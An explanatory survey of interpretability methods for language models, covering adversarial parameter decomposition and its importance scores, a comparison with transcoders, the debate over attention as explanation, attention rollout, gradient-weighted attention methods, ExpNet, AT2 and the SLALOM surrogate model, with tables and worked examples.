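Removing every subcomponent with importance 0 raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct next token from 6.6% to 5.3%. If the scores were exact, the removal would make no difference, so the subcomponents scored 0 do contribute something together. Random masks raise the loss less because they keep half of each of these subcomponents on average.

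Ignoring scores between 0 and 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01, so they seem to carry little information. Ignoring them also makes the remaining pattern much easier to interpret. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one passage in which a subcomponent wasn't important from several in which it was. It did far better when Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as important only if its score was above 0.1.

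### How the scores hold up against a stronger adversary

The table of losses doesn't include adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues tested these masks on 128 texts and increased the number of steps the adversary took.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, the divergence under random masks is about 0.24, and a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. With 160 steps or more, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, because it gives high probability to wrong tokens. This happens even though the adversary changes only subcomponents that, according to their scores, can be wholly or partly removed.

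An importance of 0 therefore means that removing a subcomponent usually does limited harm, including in combinations that a weak adversary finds. It doesn't guarantee that the subcomponent is safe to remove in every combination. The high divergences are hard to dismiss as noise, since 128 texts share the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is needed to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model.

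The adversarial loss improved the scores. In an otherwise identical run without it, the adversary could find masks that made the predictions worse than random. The loss on real text was also higher, especially when the sources were small enough to remove the unnecessary subcomponents almost completely. This is probably because random masks hardly ever make all the sources small at once. With nearly 10,000 unnecessary subcomponents at a position, the average of their random sources is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51.

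The princess example shows that a weaker test can be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that matter for one prediction, "her" after "lost", which the original model gives a probability of 0.586. They started from the scoring transformer's importance scores and adjusted them directly, keeping the probability of "her" high while a penalty pushed the scores down. They did this once with the scores themselves as masks and once with random and adversarial masks.

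| Masks used to adjust the scores | Subcomponents left | "her" with importances as masks | "her" with random masks | "her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents seem to explain the prediction completely, and they give "her" a higher probability than the original model does. But they leave out the parts that suppress other possible words. When the adversary restores some of the discarded subcomponents, the probability of "her" falls to nearly zero. Adjusting the scores with random masks alone left 14 subcomponents, which failed in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published methods that use learned masks to find important parts have this problem, because those methods don't test against an adversary.

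### Other interventions

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* used the released decomposition to test whether the importance scores help find subcomponents that work together. One method grouped subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions, and two others used gradients. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the score-based groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the gradient-based groups. Keeping only the score-based groups restored 99.9% of the prediction, while keeping only the gradient-based groups restored almost none of it.

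The same pattern held on average for pronouns and closing brackets, although removing the gradient-based groups disturbed unrelated text less. These results are good evidence that the scores reflect which subcomponents work together. They don't show that each score is accurate, and Mayner didn't compare the scores with those from a local function.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that is important after the eyes of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output vector to make the model continue with "o". According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the edited model predicts shocked faces for all emoticons. The edit needed no training, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example because few subcomponents seemed to be involved in emoticons.

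### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative for breaking up feed-forward blocks. A transcoder is a wide network that approximates a block while using only a few of its own units at a time. Each unit's activity serves as a kind of importance score. Some transcoders approximate one layer, and others write to several.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward blocks and measured how much the model's loss rose. For the same number of active parts, the loss rose less with adVersarial Parameter Decomposition than with either type of transcoder, whether they counted active parts per matrix, per feed-forward block or by total number of weights. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations, whereas the decomposition learns to match the final output.

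They therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. When transcoders replace several blocks, each can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain errors from earlier replacements. The table gives the rise in loss for the transcoders that imitate one layer.

| Method | Tested with original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
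| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| adVersarial Parameter Decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

With matched objectives, the decomposition no longer has a clear advantage. The best transcoders do better under the conditions they were trained for but fail under the others, because they learn to compensate for one pattern of errors. The decomposition works about equally well under both sets of conditions, probably because its training includes many different ablations.

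The method also uses about the same number of subcomponents when more are available. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, and the number in use (active at least once per million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

The subcomponents vary between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting values and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was only 0.28 for the rank-one matrices. It was about 0.5 for their input and output vectors separately, compared with 0.81 for the units of one-layer transcoders. An importance score therefore applies to a subcomponent from one run, and another run may not produce the same subcomponent.

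### The choice of importance function

For other target models, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend a scoring transformer with between half and twice as many layers as the target. Its vectors should be wider than the target's, because they have to hold information from all the target's layers, and its feed-forward blocks should be about four times as wide as its vectors. Larger targets will probably need larger scoring transformers. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't studied the choice of size closely, so these are rules of thumb.

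They also think a standard transformer is a fairly simple design for such a difficult task and expect better designs to predict importance more accurately. One proposal is to replace each subcomponent's single score with a cut-off for how detailed an explanation must be before it includes that subcomponent. Researchers could then choose between a short, rough explanation and a longer, more exact one without training a new decomposition.

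It is unclear how much the scoring transformer contributes to the results. Earlier versions of the method used several simpler networks without attention, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how the transformer's scores compare with those networks' scores. They tested the effect of adversarial masks with a run that left them out. The effect of context could be tested in a similar way, with a run that uses a local importance function or one that uses a causal mask in the scoring transformer.

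*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai trained adVersarial Parameter Decomposition on one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, which also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces but determines which are active from the activation at a single position. To test whether each piece was active in a consistent kind of context, they had a language model pick the odd passage out of five, a task where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

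| Target model | adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, with a scoring transformer | Cao and colleagues' method, with a local function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Counting only importances above 0.01 or 0.1 didn't help on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues also removed pieces from the weights to change chosen features of the matrix's output. With their own method, the effect on those features, relative to all others, was 2.7 to 6.7 times as strong as when they removed random pieces. With adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, it was no stronger than with random pieces.

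These results are a serious warning about applying the method to larger models, but they don't show that local functions are better, because the two methods also have different training objectives. Cao and colleagues' method learns to reproduce the matrix's output directly, while adVersarial Parameter Decomposition learns from changes in the model's final predictions, many layers later. When Cao and colleagues added their objective to adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, its scores rose to 43%, 25% and 24%, so the objective explains only a small part of the gap.

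The conditions also differed from those in the original study. Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 13 billion. Because they decomposed only one matrix, the scoring transformer had no information from other layers. They also used the same learning rates and the same penalty on importance for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say these settings usually need the most adjustment for each new model.

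## Turning attention maps into token scores: fixed rules, ExpNet and AT2

The scoring transformer in adVersarial Parameter Decomposition uses 539 million weights to compute how the tokens of a text affect one another. The target model already computes something similar in its attention weights, which record how much each position takes from every other position. Several methods turn these attention weights into importance scores for tokens. Because the target model supplies the context, the importance function can be tiny. Of the learned functions in this section, ExpNet has 417 weights and AT2 has one coefficient per attention head.

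An attention weight only shows how much of a value vector a head copies, though. It doesn't show whether the copied information changes the output, which researchers have argued about since 2019.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the predictions.

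Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match the effect of leaving out each word, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. They measured the match using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was about 0.3 on IMDB film reviews and at most 0.14 for sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a second set of weights that focused on "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

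In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model, not just its attention layer. They proposed four tests, including one that compares learned attention with uniform weights. Alternative weights that left the predictions unchanged did poorly on a simple diagnostic, so the original experiments did not rule out attention as an explanation.

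A likely cause of the low agreement is that a BiLSTM's activation at "waste" also carries information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention in a transformer has the same problem in every layer after the first.

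*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) trains two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves, which are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, as rank 0 or rank 1. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The input is a sequence of 128 numbers computed from the curve, preceded by a classification token that collects information from the sequence. The model predicts the rank from that token's final activation, with about 99% accuracy.

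The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, and across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest. But attention did not show which primes mattered most. Konda ran a representative model on a curve of rank 1, replaced the activation at one position with the activation from a curve of rank 0, and measured how much of the difference in output this restored. The table gives averages over 200 pairs of curves.

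| Position | Attention from one first-layer head | Share of the difference restored |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received less than a tenth of the attention that position 11 did. The attention column covers only one head, and all the effects are small. Replacing a single number also produces a sequence that no curve has, since the number at position 26, for example, is determined by those at 2 and 13. Even so, ranking positions by this head's attention would have put 11 first and missed 31.

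### Attention rollout

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to solve the mixing problem by tracing attention back through the layers to the original tokens. Their main method, attention rollout, first averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $A$. Row $i$ of the matrix shows how position $i$ divides its attention.

Since an attention block only adds to the vector at each position, rollout represents the unchanged part with the identity matrix $I$. It gives both parts equal weight and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

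$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

Take a text of two tokens and a model with two layers, whose attention matrices are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.76 & 0.24 \\ 0.27 & 0.73 \end{pmatrix}$$

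The top row contains the scores for the final activation at position 1, which are 0.76 for the first token and 0.24 for the second. The last layer's raw attention would have given 0.6 and 0.4.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the matrix product as a sum over paths. Information from the second token can reach position 1 in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It can also stay at position 2 in the first layer and move to position 1 in the second, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two paths add up to 0.24.

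Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the second token's two paths carry 0.1 and 0.2, so it scores 0.3, while the first token scores 1.0. Attention flow takes much more computation than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for attention flow.

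"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It compares their scores with the effect on the prediction of replacing each token in turn with an unknown-word marker. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for attention flow and 0.69 for raw attention in the first layer, but only 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer. Activations in the first layer still represent single tokens, so rollout mostly recovers information that this layer's attention already provides.

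The results were much weaker on DistilBERT, a small language model tested on film reviews. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the tests for judging importance only by the network's own behaviour and for comparing the methods only with raw attention. The first objection matters little for faithfulness, which is about the network's own behaviour. The second is more serious, because raw attention is a weak baseline.

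Rollout produces no negative scores, so it can't show that "bad" counts against a positive review. Its scores are also the same whichever output the researcher wants to explain. The calculation leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. If a head puts 90% of its attention on a token whose value vector is zero, the token gets a high score even though it contributes nothing through that head.

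Causal masks also inflate the scores of early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Suppose a text has two tokens and every head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it may use. At position 2, each layer keeps 75% of the second token's share and passes the rest to the first token. After 12 layers, the first token has 97% of the score, although no head gave it more attention than the second. Abnar and Zuidema therefore recommend correcting for the number of available positions before applying their methods to models that generate text.

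### Adding gradients to the attention map

Two methods from 2026 combine attention weights with their gradients, which makes the scores specific to a chosen output. If a head attends strongly to a word without affecting the prediction, the gradient is close to zero.

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) applies PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, to a graph with one node for each token at the input and after each layer. A six-token sentence in a six-layer model therefore gives 42 nodes. Edges connect nodes in neighbouring layers. In the best version, the weight of an edge is the attention weight times its gradient, with negative products set to zero and the result averaged over heads.

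PageRank then imagines a walker who moves from node to node. With probability 0.85, the walker follows an edge, choosing heavier edges more often, and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If $P$ contains the probabilities of following each edge and $v$ those of landing on each node after a jump, the computation repeats

$$x \leftarrow 0.85\,P x + 0.15\,v$$

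until the scores $x$ settle.

Azarkhalili and colleagues tested the scores on five datasets by masking the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the original prediction, so higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
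| Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Attention times gradient, no graph | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.348 |
| PageRank on attention alone | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| PageRank on attention times gradient | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |
| Best method from other researchers | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.396 |

Combining PageRank with the gradient scored better on every dataset than either PageRank without the gradient or the product of attention and gradient without PageRank. The combination's lead over the best other method was only 0.006 to 0.009 on four datasets, and on Yelp a form of relevance propagation did better. Rollout scored below raw attention on four of the five datasets, so tracing attention back to the input did not by itself make the scores more faithful.

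Azarkhalili and colleagues attribute their results on long reviews to PageRank's ability to follow indirect routes between tokens. In one test, they added 100 to 200 tokens of neutral text to each side of IMDB reviews and measured how many of the top 10% of tokens stayed the same. Their method kept 71%, the next best kept 68% and raw attention kept 61%.

The graph's structure gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Each edge has the same weight in both directions before normalisation, so a walker who never jumped would spend time at each node in proportion to the total weight of that node's edges, regardless of how the rest of the graph was connected. The random jumps change this somewhat, but direct connections probably account for much of each score.

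The other method is Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, or CA-LIG, which Mersha and Kalita (2026) introduced in *Explainable AI*. It applies Integrated Gradients to the activations at every layer, not just to the input embeddings, and so obtains a positive or negative score for each token at each layer. It rescales these scores, multiplies them by the layer's attention gradients, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix:

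$$\bar A^{(b)} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} \nabla A_i^{(b)} \odot r^{(b)} + I$$

Here $\nabla A_i^{(b)}$ contains the attention gradients for head $i$ in layer $b$, $r^{(b)}$ contains the rescaled token scores, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The full formula also has an adjustable term for the token scores alone, which Mersha and Kalita switched off in their experiments and which is omitted here. The method then normalises the rows and multiplies the matrices for all layers together, as in rollout.

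The signs can show that a word counts against a prediction, which rollout can't do. But multiplying two negative entries along a path gives a positive contribution, so evidence against the prediction at two successive layers can appear as support. Rescaling and multiplying also break the completeness of Integrated Gradients, so the final scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

CA-LIG takes a lot of computation. With 50 interpolation steps and 12 layers, it needs about 600 forward and backward passes per text. Mersha and Kalita recommend it for offline analysis.

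Their evidence for faithfulness comes from images. In a deletion test on image patches, the area under the curve was 0.215 for CA-LIG and 0.237 for the best rival, where lower is better. When they added patches to a blurred image instead, CA-LIG scored 0.617 and the best rival 0.567, where higher is better. For text, they only measured agreement with people, by checking how well the top-scoring words matched the words people had marked as reasons for a film review's rating. CA-LIG did better than its rivals on this test.

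### ExpNet: learning from human judgements

All the methods so far combine attention weights by a fixed rule. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, January 2026) proposes learning the rule from examples. The resulting network, ExpNet, scores the tokens of a text that BERT has classified.

ExpNet uses only the attention weights in BERT's last layer, which has 12 heads. For each token, it takes two weights from each head: the attention from the classification token to that token, and the attention in the other direction. These 24 numbers go into a hidden layer of 16 units, and a sigmoid turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. ExpNet marks a token as important if its score is above 0.5. If no token scores above 0.5, it marks the highest-scoring token.

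The training labels show which words justify the correct classification of a text. They cover three tasks:

- HateXplain, on recognising hateful or offensive posts, already had labels from human annotators.
- For SST-2, on the sentiment of film reviews, Mihaila had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet label about 6,000 training examples.
- For CoLA, on recognising ungrammatical sentences, Claude labelled about 2,400.

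Two people labelled the test examples for SST-2 and CoLA. Training and testing used only texts that BERT had classified correctly.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third to see whether it had learned something general about attention. Mihaila measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of words marked by the method that people also marked) and recall (the share of words marked by people that the method also marked).

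| Task left out of training | ExpNet | Best of 12 rival methods | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.327 | 0.133 |
| CoLA | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| HateXplain | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.362 | 0.356 |

ExpNet came first on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it. It decides for each text how many words to mark, while Mihaila made every rival mark a fixed number per task. On CoLA that number was 15, which is close to the length of a whole sentence, and several rivals had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of about 0.216. Simply marking every word would give an F1 of

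$$\frac{2 \times 0.216 \times 1}{0.216 + 1} \approx 0.355$$

The 12 rival methods scored between 0.323 and 0.356 on CoLA, all below a random baseline's 0.387, so these results give almost no information about how well the methods rank words. On SST-2, ExpNet had lower precision than the best rival (0.285 against 0.391) but much higher recall, because it marked nearly three times as many words.

A measure that depends only on the ranking of the words avoids this problem. By that measure, ExpNet was still best on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods were slightly ahead of it on CoLA and HateXplain. ExpNet's advantage may therefore come mainly from how well it sets the number of words to mark.

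ExpNet sometimes did as well or better with 12 of its 24 inputs. On HateXplain, using only the 12 weights for the attention that a token pays to the classification token gave an F1 of 0.503, compared with 0.473 for all 24. On SST-2, the 12 weights for the attention that the classification token pays to the token did as well as all 24.

ExpNet is fast because it needs no gradients or ablations. It explained 13.9 texts per second, compared with 1.1 for SHAP, 0.12 for LIME and 19.2 for raw attention.

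The labels don't measure faithfulness, because they don't depend on the target model. Two classifiers might both classify "a thrilling film by a famous director" as positive, one relying on "thrilling" and the other on "famous". People would mark "thrilling" in either case, so a method that explained both classifiers correctly would lose points on the second. Mihaila also left out misclassified texts, where a model's reasons are most likely to differ from human ones.

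Mihaila defends the choice of labels by citing known weaknesses of ablation, such as unnatural texts and parts of the model that compensate for missing ones, and considers agreement with people the better standard where explanations have to make sense to users, as in medicine. But an explanation that makes sense and is wrong about the model could be especially harmful there, because users would have little reason to question it. Without an intervention on BERT, we can't tell how often ExpNet's explanations are wrong about the model.

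### AT2: learning from ablations

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also learned how to combine attention weights, but they trained on the measured effects of ablations. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), takes a sentence from a language model's answer and scores each part of the prompt, called a source, by how much the model relied on it to generate that sentence. A source can be a token, a sentence or a passage.

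The method is based on the observation that attention heads have very different functions. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked for a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. It answered that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to exactly these three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated words. Averaging all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

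AT2 therefore learns one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $l$. The score of source $s$ is

$$w_s = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence. Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, needs 1,024 coefficients.

Suppose there are three sources and two heads. The first head divides its attention as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second as (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). With coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, the scores are

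$$0.1\,(0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) + 0.9\,(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.8) = (0.16,\ 0.11,\ 0.73)$$

A plain average would give 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45.

### How ablations train the coefficients

AT2 treats the scores as a linear surrogate model. The sum of the scores of the sources still in the prompt should predict how likely the model is to generate the same sentence. In the example, AT2 predicts that the sentence is more likely with only the third source (0.73) than with only the first two (0.27). The plain average predicts the opposite, 0.45 against 0.55. An ablation can settle which is right, and training adjusts the coefficients to match the result:

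1. Let the language model answer 2,000 prompts from a training dataset.
2. For each prompt, make 32 random selections of tokens, in which each token has a 50% chance of staying.
3. Run the model on each selection with an attention mask that hides the other tokens in every layer and head. Record the probability $p$ of the original sentence.
4. Convert each probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and suits a linear model better.
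5. Start with equal coefficients, which amounts to the plain average. Adjust them to increase the correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

Multiplying all the coefficients by 10 would not change the correlation, so the scores show the relative influence of the sources but not how far the probability would fall.

AT2 reuses its coefficients on every input, so a new text needs no ablations, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for each text. The fixed scores of Matryoshka Attribution also stay the same across inputs. AT2's token scores depend on context only through the attention weights, which change from text to text.

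### The cost and accuracy of AT2

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, explaining a sentence takes less than half as long as one forward pass, even when the software doesn't store attention weights and AT2 has to recompute them from saved activations. The example-specific surrogate models needed at least 32 forward passes per explanation for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less compute in total, including training, after about 2,000 explanations.

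Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using tasks that involved summarising news articles and answering questions from documents. They also tested it on a version of Qwen that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and included parts of that reasoning among the sources. They used 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how far the sentence's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects over many random ablations.

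The second measure is stricter than an ordinary deletion test because it checks whether the scores add up correctly for arbitrary sets of sources. A method that gives one source a greatly exaggerated score will wrongly rank sets containing that source above sets of several other sources.

On both measures, AT2 consistently did better than gradients and average attention, and about as well as surrogate models that used many ablations for each example. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. Coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

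This is much better evidence of faithfulness than ExpNet has, because the test intervenes on the model and covers texts that AT2 was not trained on. But the test uses the same kind of intervention as training, so it doesn't show whether the scores would also predict the effect of other changes, such as replacing a sentence with a different one.

A linear surrogate also can't represent interactions, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two passages contain the same fact, and the model answers correctly if it has at least one of them. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the best linear fit predicts 0.25 with neither passage, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, so it is off by 0.25 every time. It gives both passages equal credit, and the scores don't show that the model needs only one of them.

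Attention also reflects every word the model might output next. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words that support either. A source that supports only "dog" can then get a high score in an explanation of why the model wrote "cat".

### Pruning the context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to improve answers, because language models often miss relevant information in a long prompt. They tested this on the HotpotQA dataset, where each question requires information from two passages and the prompt mixes them with irrelevant ones. The model answered each question once, AT2 scored the passages, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring ones.

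On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with either average attention or surrogate models that used 32 ablations per question. Apart from generating the second answer, it took less extra computation than one forward pass. The coefficients for this experiment came from HotpotQA's own training questions.

The experiment shows that the scores are useful, but it tests faithfulness only indirectly. If the first answer was wrong because the model relied on an irrelevant passage, a faithful method should give that passage a high score, so pruning would keep the passage that caused the mistake. Better answers after pruning mean that the top-scoring passages were usually relevant to the question, but those passages may not have determined the first answer.

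### A head's attention and its usefulness

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, September 2026) provides further evidence against weighting all heads equally. It examines words that a model can translate correctly only with context. The English "it", for example, becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to. The study covered four language models translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

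Maka and colleagues distinguish three things that "a head connects a pronoun to its noun" can mean: the head attends from one to the other, the model needs it to do so, or the model would benefit if it did so more. They measured the first by the head's average attention. They tested the second by forcing the attention down to 0.01 and the third by forcing it up to 0.99, and checked how often the model preferred the correct translation in each case.

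How strongly a head attended to a relevant word often did not match how much that attention affected accuracy. In EuroLLM 1.7B, one head in layer 14 attended strongly to the ambiguous English word when the model was choosing its translation. Maka and colleagues set this attention to values from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy never changed significantly. They suspect that other heads supply the same information, such as one in layer 15 with a similar pattern. By contrast, increasing the attention of a head in layer 21 raised accuracy on German pronouns from 83.1% to 86.7%.

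Testing every head and every pair of words in this way would have taken thousands of runs per model, so Maka and colleagues used attention gradients to choose the most promising 3% for most tasks. This worked well when they averaged the gradients over a whole dataset. On single examples, however, the gradient sometimes changed sign as they varied the attention weight. A gradient can therefore be correct for a slight change in attention but have the wrong sign for a large one, such as the complete removal of a token. This problem may also affect PR-XAI and CA-LIG, which rely on the gradients from one text.

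A head that the model doesn't need, like the one in layer 14, may still attend to the right word. AT2 could reasonably give such a head a high coefficient because its attention can help predict which words the model relies on, even though ablating the head might have no effect.

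## SLALOM: separate scores for a token's value and its weight among other tokens

AT2 predicts a model's output by adding up one score per source, and LIME does the same with one score per word. People often read SHAP values this way too, expecting the output to fall by a word's score when that word is removed. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that single scores are a poor fit for transformers, because attention averages information instead of adding it up.

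SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model) is a surrogate model that gives each token two scores. The value is the token's effect when it stands alone. The importance sets how much weight that value gets when other tokens are present. This sense of "importance" is narrower than usual, since a token with high importance and a value of zero pulls the output towards neutral.

SLALOM predicts a classifier's log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive class. Log odds are 0 when both classes are equally likely.

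### Why repeated words break an additive model

An additive model gives each token a weight and sums the weights:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ may depend on the token's position $i$. Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer without positional encodings cannot match such a model on all texts up to a given length, however many layers and heads it has. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

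The proof uses a text that consists of one word, such as "perfect", repeated $k$ times:

1. Without positional encodings, all copies of the word have the same query, key and value.
2. All the dot products are therefore equal, so the softmax gives each copy a weight of $1/k$.
3. The weighted average of $k$ identical values is $k \cdot \frac{1}{k} \cdot v = v$, whatever $k$ is.
4. The rest of the layer receives the same input for one copy as for twenty, so it computes the same activation at every position.
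5. The next layer starts from identical activations, and the argument repeats.

The transformer's output is the same for every number $k$ of copies of "perfect". This also holds with a causal mask, because the copy at position $i$ then averages $i$ identical values. But if "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, an additive model without an offset must output 1.5 for one copy, 3.0 for two, 4.5 for three, and so on.

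The theorem only rules out an exact match on every text. A transformer could still come close to an additive model on ordinary texts, especially if the texts are all about the same length.

### Positional encodings and special tokens

Most real transformers have positional encodings, and BERT also puts a classification token at the start of each text. Whether the proof still works depends on these details.

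With rotary encodings, attention over copies of a single token gives the same output however many copies there are. The copies may receive unequal attention weights, but their value vectors carry no position and are therefore identical, so any weighted average of them is the same vector. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related point about the first attention layer, for any bounded positional encoding that acts only on queries and keys. In a test on Llama 2, it compares that layer's output for a single word with its output for a short prefix followed by 500 copies of the word.

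Leemann and colleagues' proof doesn't hold for inputs that start with a special token, because it treats the classification token as an ordinary token. The special token's share of the attention falls as the number of copies rises, and a head can output this share, as in the earlier proof about recovering absolute positions. *Contextual Counting* (2024) describes a trained transformer that counts this way, by attending to a start token and the items to be counted.

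| Target model | Does the repeated-word proof apply? |
|---|---|
| No positional encodings, no special token | Yes |
| Rotary encodings, no special token | Yes, because the values carry no position |
| Special token at the start | No, because the average depends on the number of copies |
| Absolute encodings added to the embeddings, as in BERT and GPT-2 | No, because the copies have different values |

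Leemann and colleagues argue that absolute encodings don't help in practice. To produce a sum, the feed-forward block after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, there are about $30{,}000^{1024}$ possible texts. The number of input–output pairs that a feed-forward block can store grows only slightly faster than its number of weights, which is a few million in BERT.

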